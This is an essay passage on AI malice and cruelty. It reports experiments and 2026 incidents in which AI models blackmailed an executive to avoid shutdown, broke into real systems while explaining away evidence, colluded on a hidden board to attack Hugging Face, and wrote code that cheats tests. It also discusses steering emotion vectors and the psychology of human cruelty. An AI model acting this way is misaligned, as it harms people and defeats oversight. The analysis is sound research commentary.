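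Once the government has refused for good, torturing the hostages takes effort and won't bring the AI any computers. The AI then has no reason to go ahead unless it expects to make more threats, in which case it may torture them so that others will believe it next time. Suppose it loses 5 units of value by carrying out the torture, but gains 30 in future ransoms from a reputation for carrying out threats. Then it is better off torturing the hostages, even though the government can no longer do anything to prevent it.

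Bostrom writes that an agent can also make its commitments credible by adopting a final goal of honouring them and letting others verify that it has done so. Such an AI might torture the hostages after a refusal even if it had no future threats to make. It still wouldn't be malicious, because it would want to keep its word as an end in itself, and it would keep a promise to release the hostages just as strictly. If it instead gave itself a final goal of hurting anyone who refused, it would have become spiteful to get what it wanted.

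This makes extortion the hardest case for anyone who thinks a superintelligence without malice would at least not be cruel. An extortionist's cruelty can be as bad as a sadist's while it lasts. The best protection may be to ensure that extortionists gain nothing from threats, though this would not discourage a sadist.

### The blackmail experiments

Language models have tried a milder form of extortion in experiments. In 2025 Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to invented emails. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes the company's account of the test. The emails implied that another AI system would soon replace the model, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail the engineer.

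Anthropic then ran similar tests on 16 models from several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes a version in which the model learned that an executive intended to shut it down that day. The model threatened to tell the man's wife and superiors about his affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's new plans could be enough to produce harmful behaviour.

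The models' behaviour fits the calculation about being switched off quite well. Blackmail was an easy way to prevent a shutdown, and the models offered to keep quiet if the executive cooperated. A model trying to ruin him could have sent the emails without asking for anything. The researchers, quoted by TechTalks, say that models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail when it was "necessary to pursue their goals". Calculation may not explain all of this behaviour, since strengthening emotion-like states inside a model can change how often it blackmails.

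The rates are a poor guide to how often a model would blackmail someone in real life. Anthropic designed the scenarios so that the models had few other ways to reach their goals, and made the evidence of the affair hard to miss. The scenarios also resembled a thriller, and the models may have been playing a part. When Claude Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, it used blackmail 55% of the time, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was probably in a test. Anthropic said it hadn't seen this behaviour in ordinary use. The models also date from the first half of 2025, and developers have changed how they train models a good deal since.

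### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed cases in which their models had harmed real organisations. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports on the largest. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of AI agents to work separately on an extremely difficult cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board and organised themselves into a hierarchy, and roughly 700 eventually joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for ways to beat the test and Hugging Face had something they could use, so they needed no grievance against the company to attack it.

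Anthropic disclosed four smaller incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises, then investigated the models' motives in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the models online. Investigators read the models' written reasoning, asked them questions at various points, and reran parts of the record with altered evidence to see whether the models would act differently.

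Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty setup, because the models kept writing that everything was simulated. It now thinks the models showed two real faults. They were reckless, meaning willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and their reasoning was biased, meaning they interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Anthropic found no case in which a model pursued goals beyond its assigned task or tried to hide what it had done.

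The most serious case involved a model called Claude Mythos 5. Investigators showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so only about 1% of the time. When investigators strengthened the evidence at one point in the record and reran the model, it became much more likely to write that its target might be real, but no less likely to carry on. It gave up its plan only when it read a message saying outright that the target was on the public internet, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

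This is almost the opposite of how we would expect a malicious agent to behave. An agent that wants to harm real people gets nothing from attacking a simulation, just as the torturer who wants a real victim gets nothing from the pill. Such an agent should be pleased to learn that its target is real, but Claude Mythos 5 stopped when it could no longer deny that its target was real.

Simple indifference doesn't fully explain the behavior either, because an agent that gave no weight to harm would not have needed to explain the evidence away. The model might have cared a little about real victims but cared more about finishing its task. Or it might have learned that admitting to real harm gets it into trouble. Anthropic found some support for the second explanation. The model admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when investigators described the question as private, and in 13% otherwise.

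The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed it to attack. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realised its surroundings were real, but continued in most reruns. These results suggest the models gave some weight to other people's interests, but too little to be relied on.

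Anthropic is cautious about all of this and admits that its first report put too much trust in what the models said they believed. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to have a belief. Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to the records for a separate investigation.

Training seems to make a considerable difference. Some of Anthropic's training exercises gave the model an impossible task and rewarded it only for accepting failure. Anthropic left these out when training the final version of Claude Mythos 5, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, and only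 after writing that they thought the situation was fake.

Training can also make a model more likely to do harm without teaching it to wish anyone harm. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of its ordinary models carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried it out in 38% of runs.

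## Does sustained cruelty need emotion or consciousness?

People, too, do a great deal of harm without wanting anyone to suffer. If the longest-lasting human cruelty is driven by ambition, duty or habit, a machine with no feelings might be able to sustain cruelty too. But such a machine might lack the motive to continue if lasting cruelty depends on hatred or on pleasure in other people's pain.

### Where human cruelty comes from

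In *Evil*, the social psychologist Roy Baumeister compared experiments on how people justify their own small wrongs with accounts by murderers, rapists and torturers. He concluded that "pure evil", meaning brutality inflicted on innocent people for pleasure, is largely a myth. He accepts that it happens, and lists sadism as one of four root causes of violence. But he thinks most violence comes from the other three: desire for gain, threatened egotism (lashing out at someone who has damaged one's high opinion of oneself), and idealism (believing that a noble goal justifies violence).

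Baumeister points out in *Human Evil* that the perpetrator's motive matters to the victim. A robber usually stops once he has the money, and a man whose pride is hurt may stop once he feels he has restored it. An idealist is harder to deal with because he may believe that his cause requires the victim's death. A sadist is worse still, because only the victim's suffering will satisfy him.

Idealism also seems to be a lasting motive for cruelty. Baumeister attributes the worst death tolls of the twentieth century to people who thought they were building a better society, including the perpetrators of the Nazi and communist mass killings. The online essay *The Three Kinds of Evil* gives a smaller example from the American South. Senator James Eastland kept supporting racial segregation after it stopped serving his interests, while Governor George Wallace took it up when it won votes and dropped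 it when it didn't. Two politicians are weak evidence, but it makes sense that people would keep acting on a belief after they no longer benefit from it.

Baumeister is fairly optimistic about reducing violence, because he thinks people have many more violent impulses than they act on. Alcohol and intense emotion weaken self-control, so better self-control would prevent a lot of harm even if the root causes remained. This is probably right about bar fights, but it is much less reassuring about idealists, who may need a good deal of self-control to carry out a long campaign of killing. In an agent whose settled goal was to hurt people, more self-control would make the harm worse.

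### Arendt on Eichmann

Adolf Eichmann, an SS officer, organised the transport of Jews from across Europe to the death camps. The philosopher Hannah Arendt reported on his 1961 trial in Jerusalem. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), she described him as a man who spoke in clichés, worried about his career and seemed unable to see anything from another person's point of view. She called what she saw "the banality of evil", and she didn't think he had any deep hatred of Jews.

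Some of Arendt's evidence comes from Hungary in late 1944. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, could see that Germany was losing and wanted to stop the deportations, but Eichmann obstructed him. Someone who cared only about his career would have gone along with his superior. Arendt argued that Eichmann regarded Hitler's will as the law, so he felt bound by conscience to carry on. If she was right, a sense of duty can sustain mass murder even after the killing stops being useful to the murderer.

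Later historians found much more hatred in Eichmann than Arendt did. David Cesarani's biography (2004) argues that he became a committed antisemite during his career, and criticises Arendt for attending only part of the trial. Bettina Stangneth's *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011) draws on recordings and papers from his years in hiding in Argentina, most of which Arendt never saw. In 1957 Eichmann told Willem Sassen, a journalist who had served in the Waffen-SS, that he would have been satisfied if the Nazis had killed all 10.3 million Jews they had counted. He also described himself as an idealist who had done more than take orders. His dull manner at the trial was at least partly an act. The Holocaust historian Christopher Browning thinks that Arendt's idea fits many perpetrators, but that Eichmann fooled her by pretending to be that kind of perpetrator.

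Eichmann is therefore a poor example of cruelty without ill will, though he may show that a person can bear ill will without much passion. He spent much of the war on timetables and negotiations. He also told his interrogators that the killings he witnessed had upset him badly. As a defendant he had reason to say so, but if it was true, he worked for years to bring about deaths that he found very hard to watch.

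### Everyday sadists in the laboratory

Some people seem to enjoy cruelty. In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) tested whether people's answers to questionnaires about enjoying others' pain predicted cruel behaviour.

In their first experiment, 71 psychology students each chose one of four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets or enduring the pain of ice water. The killing involved dropping live pill bugs into a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching sound. Each bug came in a cup labelled with its name (Muffin, Ike or Tootsie), and a hidden barrier kept the bugs safe. About 27% of the students chose to kill and another 27% chose to help. A student who scored one standard deviation higher on sadism had roughly twice the odds of choosing to kill, after the researchers allowed for gender,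 fear of bugs and other unpleasant personality traits.

Among students with high sadism scores, those who killed bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than those who chose another job. Students with low scores reported about the same pleasure either way. The students chose their own jobs, though, so those who killed bugs may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The second experiment is more relevant to malice, because it tested whether people would make an effort to hurt someone. Another 71 students played a computer game in which the winner of each round could blast the loser with loud noise. The opponent was fictitious and never chose to blast them, so they had nothing to avenge. Some of the students could deliver a blast immediately. The others had to count how often a particular letter appeared in several paragraphs of nonsense text before each blast.

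Both sadism and psychopathy predicted how harshly students treated their opponent when blasting took no work. When students had to count letters to do it, sadism was the only one of the unpleasant traits that clearly correlated with doing the work (r = 0.40). Counting letters is a small example of the burden that Schopenhauer's malicious person is willing to bear.

However, the evidence for this is thin. Only 39 students were in the group that had to work. Once Buckels and colleagues allowed for the other traits, a link as strong as theirs would turn up by chance about 8% of the time even if sadism made no difference, and the usual cut-off is 5%. These numbers don't support their claim that only sadists were willing to work to hurt an innocent person. A newer experiment, *Examining motivational profiles in the dark personality tetrad*, similarly found that people with higher sadism scores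 needed fewer points to tempt them towards unpleasant images, though looking at a picture doesn't hurt anyone.

There is also some doubt about what the questionnaires measure. Blötner and Mokros (2023), in *The next distinction without a difference*, asked whether psychopathy and sadism scales assess the same thing, and a follow-up study in 2024 concluded that the scales are redundant. If so, some of the people researchers call sadists may just be unusually callous, and the second experiment would distinguish malice from indifference less clearly than it was supposed to.

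In *Those who (enjoy to) hurt*, Lobbestael, Wolf and colleagues (2024) gave 120 people similar tasks and asked how much pleasure they felt before and after. Enjoyment was fairly uncommon, with 11% feeling more pleasure after grinding bugs and 20% after blasting someone with noise, according to Dolan (2025) in *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind of pleasure*. People who scored high on coldheartedness enjoyed the grinding more, but they didn't grind more bugs.

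### How long the pleasure lasts

Buckels and colleagues call sadism "self-sustaining" because the cruelty is its own reward, so a sadist doesn't need money or an insult as a motive. How he feels afterwards may affect whether he keeps going. *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (Chester, DeWall and Enjaian, 2019) reports eight experiments on this, with a total of 2,255 people. Participants could choose, for example, how loud a noise to play into someone's headphones or how much hot sauce to give to a person who hated spicy food. People with higher sadism scores were more aggressive, towards both innocent targets and those who had provoked them, and felt more pleasure while doing so.

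In one of the experiments, the researchers told half of the participants that their noise blasts had given the other person a painful migraine, and told the rest that the blasts had been only a little annoying. David Chester reports in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that sadists enjoyed themselves more than other participants did if they thought the victim had suffered, but less if they thought the blasts had done no harm.

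The pleasure didn't last, and soon after the aggression sadistic participants reported more negative feelings, such as sadness and anger. Chester compares this to a hangover, and suggests that a sadist might look for another victim to get rid of it, as an alcoholic might have another drink. The bad mood could also discourage him from hurting someone again. The experiments measured how people felt shortly after a single episode, so we can't tell from them which happens more often.

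Cruelty may also get easier with practice. *The root causes of evil*, a university course page, describes Baumeister and the psychologist Keith Campbell's theory of sadism, which is based on opponent processes. When something upsets the body's balance, a second reaction sets in to restore it. Hurting someone might at first cause distress, followed by a pleasant feeling of recovery. With repetition, the distress weakens relative to the recovery, until the experience as a whole is pleasant. *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, a research review, describes a bug-grinding experiment that fits this theory quite well. People told to begin by grinding five bugs showed a more favourable change in their feelings than people told to begin with one.

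In this theory the pleasure follows the distress, whereas Chester and colleagues found pleasure first and a bad mood later. Both patterns could occur, perhaps in different people. Either way, someone who is cruel for pleasure has to keep seeking more of it, and his interest may depend on his mood or on how much he has had recently. Ideology and duty don't need renewing in the same way, so a clerk who thinks the deportations are necessary can stamp the papers even on a day when he feels nothing.

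People often have several of these motives at once. Quansah and Gagnon (2023), in *Toward an Integrative Approach to the Study of Positive-Affect-Related Aggression*, observe that even non-violent people can feel good after an aggressive act, and give the example of a soldier who is elated after shooting to kill for his flag. The soldier might have fired without the elation, but it could make it easier for him to shoot again.

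### Is pleasure necessary for malice?

In *Ethics, Evil, and Fiction* (1997), Colin McGinn makes pleasure in other people's pain central to an evil character. Calder's example of John, who hates the pleasure he takes in others' pain, suggests that this pleasure isn't enough to make someone evil. Someone could still argue that it is necessary, and that an agent incapable of pleasure therefore couldn't be truly malicious.

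The experiments give this argument some support. Chester and colleagues found that pleasure during aggression accounted for much of the link between sadism and aggression. But their migraine experiment suggests that the sadists cared about more than their own pleasure. Sadists in both groups had pressed the same buttons, and their pleasure came from learning that somebody had suffered. They seem to have enjoyed the suffering because they already wanted it, as Butler would have expected.

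Willingness to hurt people and enjoyment of their pain are also partly separate. *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy* describes a study in which participants read short stories about people suffering emotional harm. Scores for everyday sadism correlated at 0.37 with willingness to inflict similar harm, but only at 0.13 with feeling good about what happened in the stories. Willingness could come from callousness, so these figures don't prove that anyone wanted harm for its own sake, but they do suggest that a cruel disposition involves more than pleasure.

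Suppose a man has enjoyed sending his brother vicious letters for years, until an illness takes away his ability to feel pleasure. He keeps writing, checks whether each letter hurt, and writes a worse one if it didn't. It would be strange to say that his malice ended when he stopped enjoying it. Addicts can similarly crave a drug long after it has stopped giving them much pleasure, and the neuroscientist Kent Berridge has found that wanting a reward and liking it depend on partly different brain systems.

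So a desire for harm seems enough for malice. McGinn could reply that the brother had a worse character while he still enjoyed it. Many people would agree, but the letters are just as vicious either way.

### An agent that feels nothing

The brother still has experiences, including perhaps an urge to write. A hypothetical machine with no experiences of any kind controls pain relief in a large hospital. It works out which patients would suffer most from a late dose, delays their doses, and blames the supplier when nurses complain. It gains nothing from this beyond the patients' suffering. If someone offers it forged records of patients in agony, it ignores the records and looks for real patients.

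The machine is malicious if it can want anything, but some philosophers would say it can't. John Searle argued in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that a state counts as mental only if it could, in principle, become conscious. On this view the machine has no desires, because nothing in it could become conscious.

People may have hostile motives that they aren't aware of, but that doesn't settle whether cruelty needs consciousness. In three studies of pranks with 990 Canadian students, Burris, Burns and Garth examined whether pranksters who are sensitive to disrespect and brood over their anger might be hostile without knowing it. Even if they are, Searle could say that their hostility, unlike anything in the hospital machine, could become conscious, for instance after an honest conversation with a friend.

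People trying to protect the patients hardly need to know whether the machine is conscious or has emotions. If the staff think it has a faulty clock, they will replace the clock and expect the delays to end. If they think it is indifferent to pain and only trying to save money, they might give it a bigger budget. If they realise it is seeking suffering, they will expect it to find another method after every repair, and they will take it off the wards. "Malicious" is the most useful description because it lets the staff predict what the machine will do next.

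If we learned that the machine felt nothing, some of these predictions would change, mostly for the worse. A human sadist might get bored or feel too miserable to continue. A machine without moods would not be interrupted in these ways unless its designers had built in something that worked similarly.

Consciousness matters more for blame. *Human Nature and Pure Evil* quotes an example from the psychologist Paul Bloom. One man thrashes in his sleep and breaks his wife's nose, while another waits until his wife is asleep and hits her on purpose. Only the second man is to blame, because only he chose to do it. The hospital machine seems more like the second man, since it picks its victims and hides the evidence. But he was also conscious, which the machine never is. He could have imagined how the blow would feel, and he might feel guilty about it later.

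Whether we should blame the machine therefore depends on what blame is. If blaming someone means judging that their conduct aimed at something terrible, the machine deserves blame. If it also means demanding remorse, blaming something that can't feel remorse makes little sense, and punishment wouldn't hurt it either. The second account seems closer to how people normally blame each other. The hospital would do better to switch the machine off and find out who built it than to blame it.

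Calling the machine malicious also doesn't settle whether it has moral status. Peter Singer and many other philosophers think only beings that can feel have interests, so dismantling a machine that feels nothing would not wrong it. Shelly Kagan, in *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), takes seriously the view that an agent with preferences could count morally even if it felt nothing. On that view, frustrating the machine's preferences might matter a little, though surely less than the patients' pain. If the machine could suffer, its suffering would matter too, just as a cruel person's does.

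### Functional emotions and activation steering

A system might have states that influence its behavior as emotions would, even if it feels nothing. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) report finding such states, which they call functional emotions, in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They think the model learned its representations of emotions from human writing, because keeping track of a customer's anger, for example, makes it easier to predict what the customer will write next.

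As a language model reads or writes, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, which researchers call its activations. To find the pattern for a particular emotion, Sofroniew and colleagues began with 171 emotion words, including "calm", "desperate", "spiteful" and "vengeful". They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each word, in which a character felt the emotion but the text never named it. They recorded the model's activations on these stories and calculated

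*v*(emotion) = average activations for that emotion − average activations across all the emotions

They then removed patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text. The result, which they call an emotion vector, is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to one emotion.

These vectors respond to the meaning of a text, not only to emotional words. In messages that differed only in how much of the painkiller Tylenol the user mentioned taking, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to dangerous levels.

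Finding a pattern doesn't prove that it has any effect on what the model does. Activation steering is a way to test this. While the model is working, researchers add some of the emotion vector to its activations and see whether its behaviour changes:

new activations = old activations + *s* × *N* × *v*

Here *v* is the emotion vector scaled to a length of one, *N* is the usual size of the activations at that layer, and *s* is the strength of the push. A strength of 0.05 adds a change about 5% as large as the activations. A negative strength pushes the model away from the emotion. The prompt stays the same, so a change in behaviour can't be a response to new instructions.

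In one test, the model chose between pairs of activities, such as formatting data or helping to defraud elderly people. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity made it more likely to choose that activity. Steering with the "hostile" vector made it less likely to do so, whereas a sadist in a hostile state might have found the activity more attractive.

### Desperation, calm and anger

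Sofroniew and colleagues then used a version of the blackmail test in which the model finds out that an executive who is about to replace it is having an affair. They used an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the test too often to blackmail anyone. Without steering, the early version blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. The paper gives this figure for one scenario, but Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), gives it for a set of similar ones.

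Fairly small pushes had very large effects.

| Steering at strength 0.05 | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards desperation | 72% |
| Away from desperation | 0% |
| Towards calm | 0% |
| Away from calm | 66% |

Desperate versions of the model wrote that threatening the executive was their only chance to survive. When the researchers suppressed calm, the model's writing became frantic, with whole sentences in capital letters.

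Blackmail increased with anger up to a strength of about 0.025, then declined. At 0.1, the model became so angry in its writing that it told the whole company about the affair. This removed its leverage, since the executive no longer had a secret to protect. Strongly suppressing calm often led to the same result.

Steering the model towards either happiness or sadness reduced blackmail, so whether an emotion was pleasant didn't explain these effects. Reducing nervousness increased blackmail. The model usually expressed moral doubts even when it went on to blackmail someone, but when it was less nervous it expressed few of them and calmly argued that its actions were ethical.

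The results were similar for cheating. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model seven programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly, and counted how often it wrote code that passed the tests without doing the job. As they moved from strongly suppressing desperation to strongly adding it, cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. Moving from very little calm to a lot reduced cheating from about 65% to about 10%. In some of the desperate runs, the model's written reasoning was composed, so a reader couldn't have told from it that anything like desperation was affecting the model.

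The emotion vectors mostly reflected whichever emotion was most relevant to the next few words of a text, and the same vectors represented the emotions of the model's own character, the user and people in stories. A person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the model's "sad" vector might not stay active. The researchers tried to find a lasting emotional state by training a detector on conversations in which a character hid or didn't express an emotion. The detector worked well on similar conversations, but on ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content, so the researchers weren't convinced that it had found a lasting state.

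Lasting states might still exist in a form that their methods missed. A model can also look back at earlier text and bring up the same emotion again when it becomes relevant. A grudge could therefore last through a conversation without staying active the whole time, much as Eichmann presumably organized deportations without being constantly angry.

Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything. Steering shows that these internal patterns affect behaviour, but the result would be the same whether or not the model had experiences. The experiment is evidence that functional emotions can drive harmful behaviour, but it doesn't settle whether harmful behaviour requires them. The "desperate" blackmail also needn't be malicious, since the model was mostly trying to avoid replacement.

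### Does hatred make an agent a worse strategist?

In the experiment, strong anger disrupted the model's planning, and the executive had no reason left to give in to the model. This mistake might seem to support the reassuring idea that hatred clouds judgment, so a truly hateful agent would defeat itself. The idea has some basis, because planning a long campaign against somebody requires patience, and a furious agent may do whatever is most satisfying at the time.

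But telling everybody about the affair was a mistake only if the model was still trying to avoid replacement. If its aim had become to ruin the executive, this was a good way to do it, and an offer to keep quiet would have risked letting him escape. The angry model wrote "Let him BURN", which sounds more like an aim to ruin him. So the experiment may show an agent changing its goal, at least for a moment, rather than pursuing the same goal less competently.

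Anger also differs from hatred. In people, anger tends to flare up and fade, whereas someone can hate a rival for decades and be careful about it. The "angry" vector even became active when a user asked for help getting low-income young people to spend more on a gambling-like game, which the model refused. The anger seems to have been on behalf of the potential victims.

Research on revenge gives another reason for doubt. Neuroscience News' *Sadism Leads Certain People to Seek Vengeance, Study Finds* reports Chester and DeWall's finding that people inclined to seek revenge were more impulsive when they felt strong emotions but also more likely to plan their behaviour in advance. Chester and DeWall call the resulting acts "planned malice".

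The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a narrow basis for any general law about hatred because it involved only one model in an invented office. Steering a model strongly enough with any emotion vector might also disrupt its planning. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs*, a commentary from a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, calls it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in brains. It is even less clear what they could teach us about a superintelligence with a different design.

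Even if strong emotion does impair strategy, that would hinder only agents whose malice depends on such emotion. The hospital machine doesn't get angry. It could, without strain, pass up a chance to hurt one patient today if waiting would let it hurt a hundred next month.

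## How could ill will arise in a machine that never evolved?

The hospital machine is imaginary, and it isn't obvious how a real machine could come to want patients to suffer. Human cruelty is easier to explain. People's ancestors competed for food, mates and rank over millions of years, and those who fought rivals and took revenge on enemies often left more descendants. A computer program has no such ancestors, so many scientists think it would have no reason to become cruel, however clever it became.

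### The reassuring argument

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker describes intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and distinguishes it from wanting something. In his view, humans combine intelligence with a desire to dominate rivals because natural selection, a competitive process, happened to produce both.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight but don't make it want to. They argue that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection gave them one, whereas AI systems "did not pass through the crucible of natural selection". Part of their evidence is that female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the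 strongest get to mate. They suggest that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

LeCun remains unworried. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in every domain, but that "we will still be their boss". When Forlini (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026) asked him about the attack on Hugging Face, he answered that the agents had done what people asked of them, and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed-off environments that should have contained them. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker grants that AI poses some real dangers but thinks that predictions of doom may do more harm than good.

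The argument is right that intelligence doesn't automatically bring a wish to dominate. But it relies on the same separation of intelligence from goals as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Zador and LeCun write that intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it", and some of those could be cruel. A machine's lack of ancestors shows only that it won't inherit malice from them. Concluding that it can't become malicious at all requires two more assumptions, that only natural selection produces malice and that AI systems will never undergo it. Critics have questioned both.

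### Are AI systems already evolving?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks that natural selection is already at work on AI. The biologist Richard Lewontin held that natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some traits help them survive and reproduce. None of this requires DNA. According to the argument, which Boudry (2025) explains in *The Selfish Machine*, AI meets these conditions because models differ from each other, each generation builds on the one before, and the market discards the models that lose. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to favour systems that deceive people, seek power and have few scruples. An AI that only has to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that has to obey it, so it may earn its owner more money.

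An agent can be selfish in this way without malice. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. They need no ill will towards the cubs to do this. So even if Hendrycks is right, natural selection would usually produce agents that are ruthlessly indifferent to people. It would produce malice only where wanting to hurt someone gave an agent more of an advantage than not caring about them.

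Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that this will make AI selfish. Dogs meet the conditions too, and most dogs are friendly, because breeders don't let aggressive ones reproduce. They think the outcome depends on whether selection is blind or guided by someone who knows what they want. An animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that standard AI is thoroughly domesticated. Companies decide which models to build and release, and their customers want helpful ones.

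Fierce competition needn't change this. Boudry points out that airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash. Even a government that wanted killer robots would want ones that obeyed it. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could evolve into something very dangerous if they ever "go feral", reproducing on their own without human supervision.

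The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think that AI capable of evolving is closer than it looks. Their paper *Evolvable AI* distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which humans choose what to select for, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls. An early example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a computer world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, and then other parasites that lived off them. AI systems could also evolve much faster than animals. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they could pass on what they had learned and improve themselves by design, without waiting for lucky mutations.

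Müller and colleagues also doubt that the comparison with domestication is reassuring. Farmers breed cows for milk, which doesn't make the cows harder to control, but developers breed AI for cognitive ability, the trait that lets humans control other animals. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess computers have far surpassed every grandmaster without becoming any harder to control. This is a weak reply, because a chess computer knows nothing beyond the board, whereas an AI that understands its owners could use that understanding to resist their control.

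Their other main objection is that nobody controls the breeding. Anyone can copy and alter a model whose developer has published its weights, and some people will choose versions that are good at evading filters or attacking computers. Boudry answers that this still isn't blind selection, since medieval dogs also had thousands of breeders and didn't all become vicious. He seems right about that, but domestication still gives little protection, because guided selection produces whatever breeders reward. Boudry acknowledges this in the case of dogs bred for aggression, and breeders can also reward the wrong trait by accident.

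### Does a goal need an evolutionary history?

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry has a more basic reason for doubting that machines could bear anyone ill will, which is that he thinks the word "goal" misleads people. In his view, an animal's goals are lasting drives that belong to a creature with something at stake, while a program's goals are narrow targets that depend on context. A language model does nothing unless someone prompts it. He draws the same contrast for deception. A moth whose wings mimic something else gains from the trick because it helps the moth's genes spread. A language model's future doesn't depend in this way on whether it fools anyone, so he thinks it produces only the appearance of deception.

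This describes an important difference between moths and language models, but it doesn't show that a machine can't seek harm, because what an agent seeks now is separate from how it came to seek it. An exact copy of an avenger, assembled from raw atoms, would have no ancestors but would hunt the same enemy. His point about context is a better reason for optimism, since a target that disappears at the end of a task can't support lasting malice, but it is less reassuring about agents built to work for weeks on one project.

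Evolution made people vengeful because being vengeful was an advantage in certain circumstances. Training can create some of the same circumstances, since it adjusts a system, or picks the best of several, according to a score. Macé and colleagues describe four ways this might produce a spiteful goal, none of which requires a machine to reproduce in the wild.

### Spite as a bargaining advantage

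Spite can benefit a person because others make concessions to avoid it. Economists study this with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide 10 units and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing.

A responder who cares only about its own share will accept any offer above zero, so the proposer can offer it almost nothing. Suppose instead that the responder is spiteful and values its own share minus *s* times the proposer's. If it is offered *x*, the proposer keeps 10 − *x*, and the offer is worth

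*u* = *x* − *s*(10 − *x*)

Refusing is worth 0, because neither side gets anything. The responder therefore accepts only if *u* is at least 0, which means that

*x* ≥ 10*s* / (1 + *s*)

| Spite (*s*) | Lowest offer the responder accepts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 |

A proposer who can see that *s* is 0.5 will offer 3.33, because the responder would reject a lower offer and leave the proposer with nothing. The spiteful responder gets 3.33 units, while the unspiteful one gets almost none. If developers keep whichever responders collect the most units, they will keep the spiteful ones, even though no responder has yet hurt anybody. The deal is still worth nothing to the spiteful responder by its own measure, since *u* is exactly 0 at that offer.

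All this requires the proposer to see the spite. Suppose it can't, and offers everyone 2. The unspiteful responder accepts. The spiteful one values the offer at 2 − 0.5 × 8 = −2, so it refuses and gets nothing. If the proposer offers 4 instead, both responders accept and get 4. Hidden spite never earns a responder more and sometimes makes it lose a deal, so selection will tend to remove it. Macé and colleagues note that game theorists have found the same in more general models.

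People show their spite through their faces and reputations. AI systems might show it much more clearly if they can inspect one another's code or test copies of one another. Such openness would usually be good, but it could also make real spite more useful. A machine that others can't check does better to fake spite and then take whatever it can get. Even if they can check, a final goal of keeping its word would work as well as spite.

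Spite also stops being useful once it is common. If the proposer has a spite of *t*, it prefers no deal to handing over more than 10/(1 + *t*), so a deal is possible only if *s* × *t* is no more than 1. If both have a spite of 2, each insists on at least 6.67 of the 10 units and they never agree.

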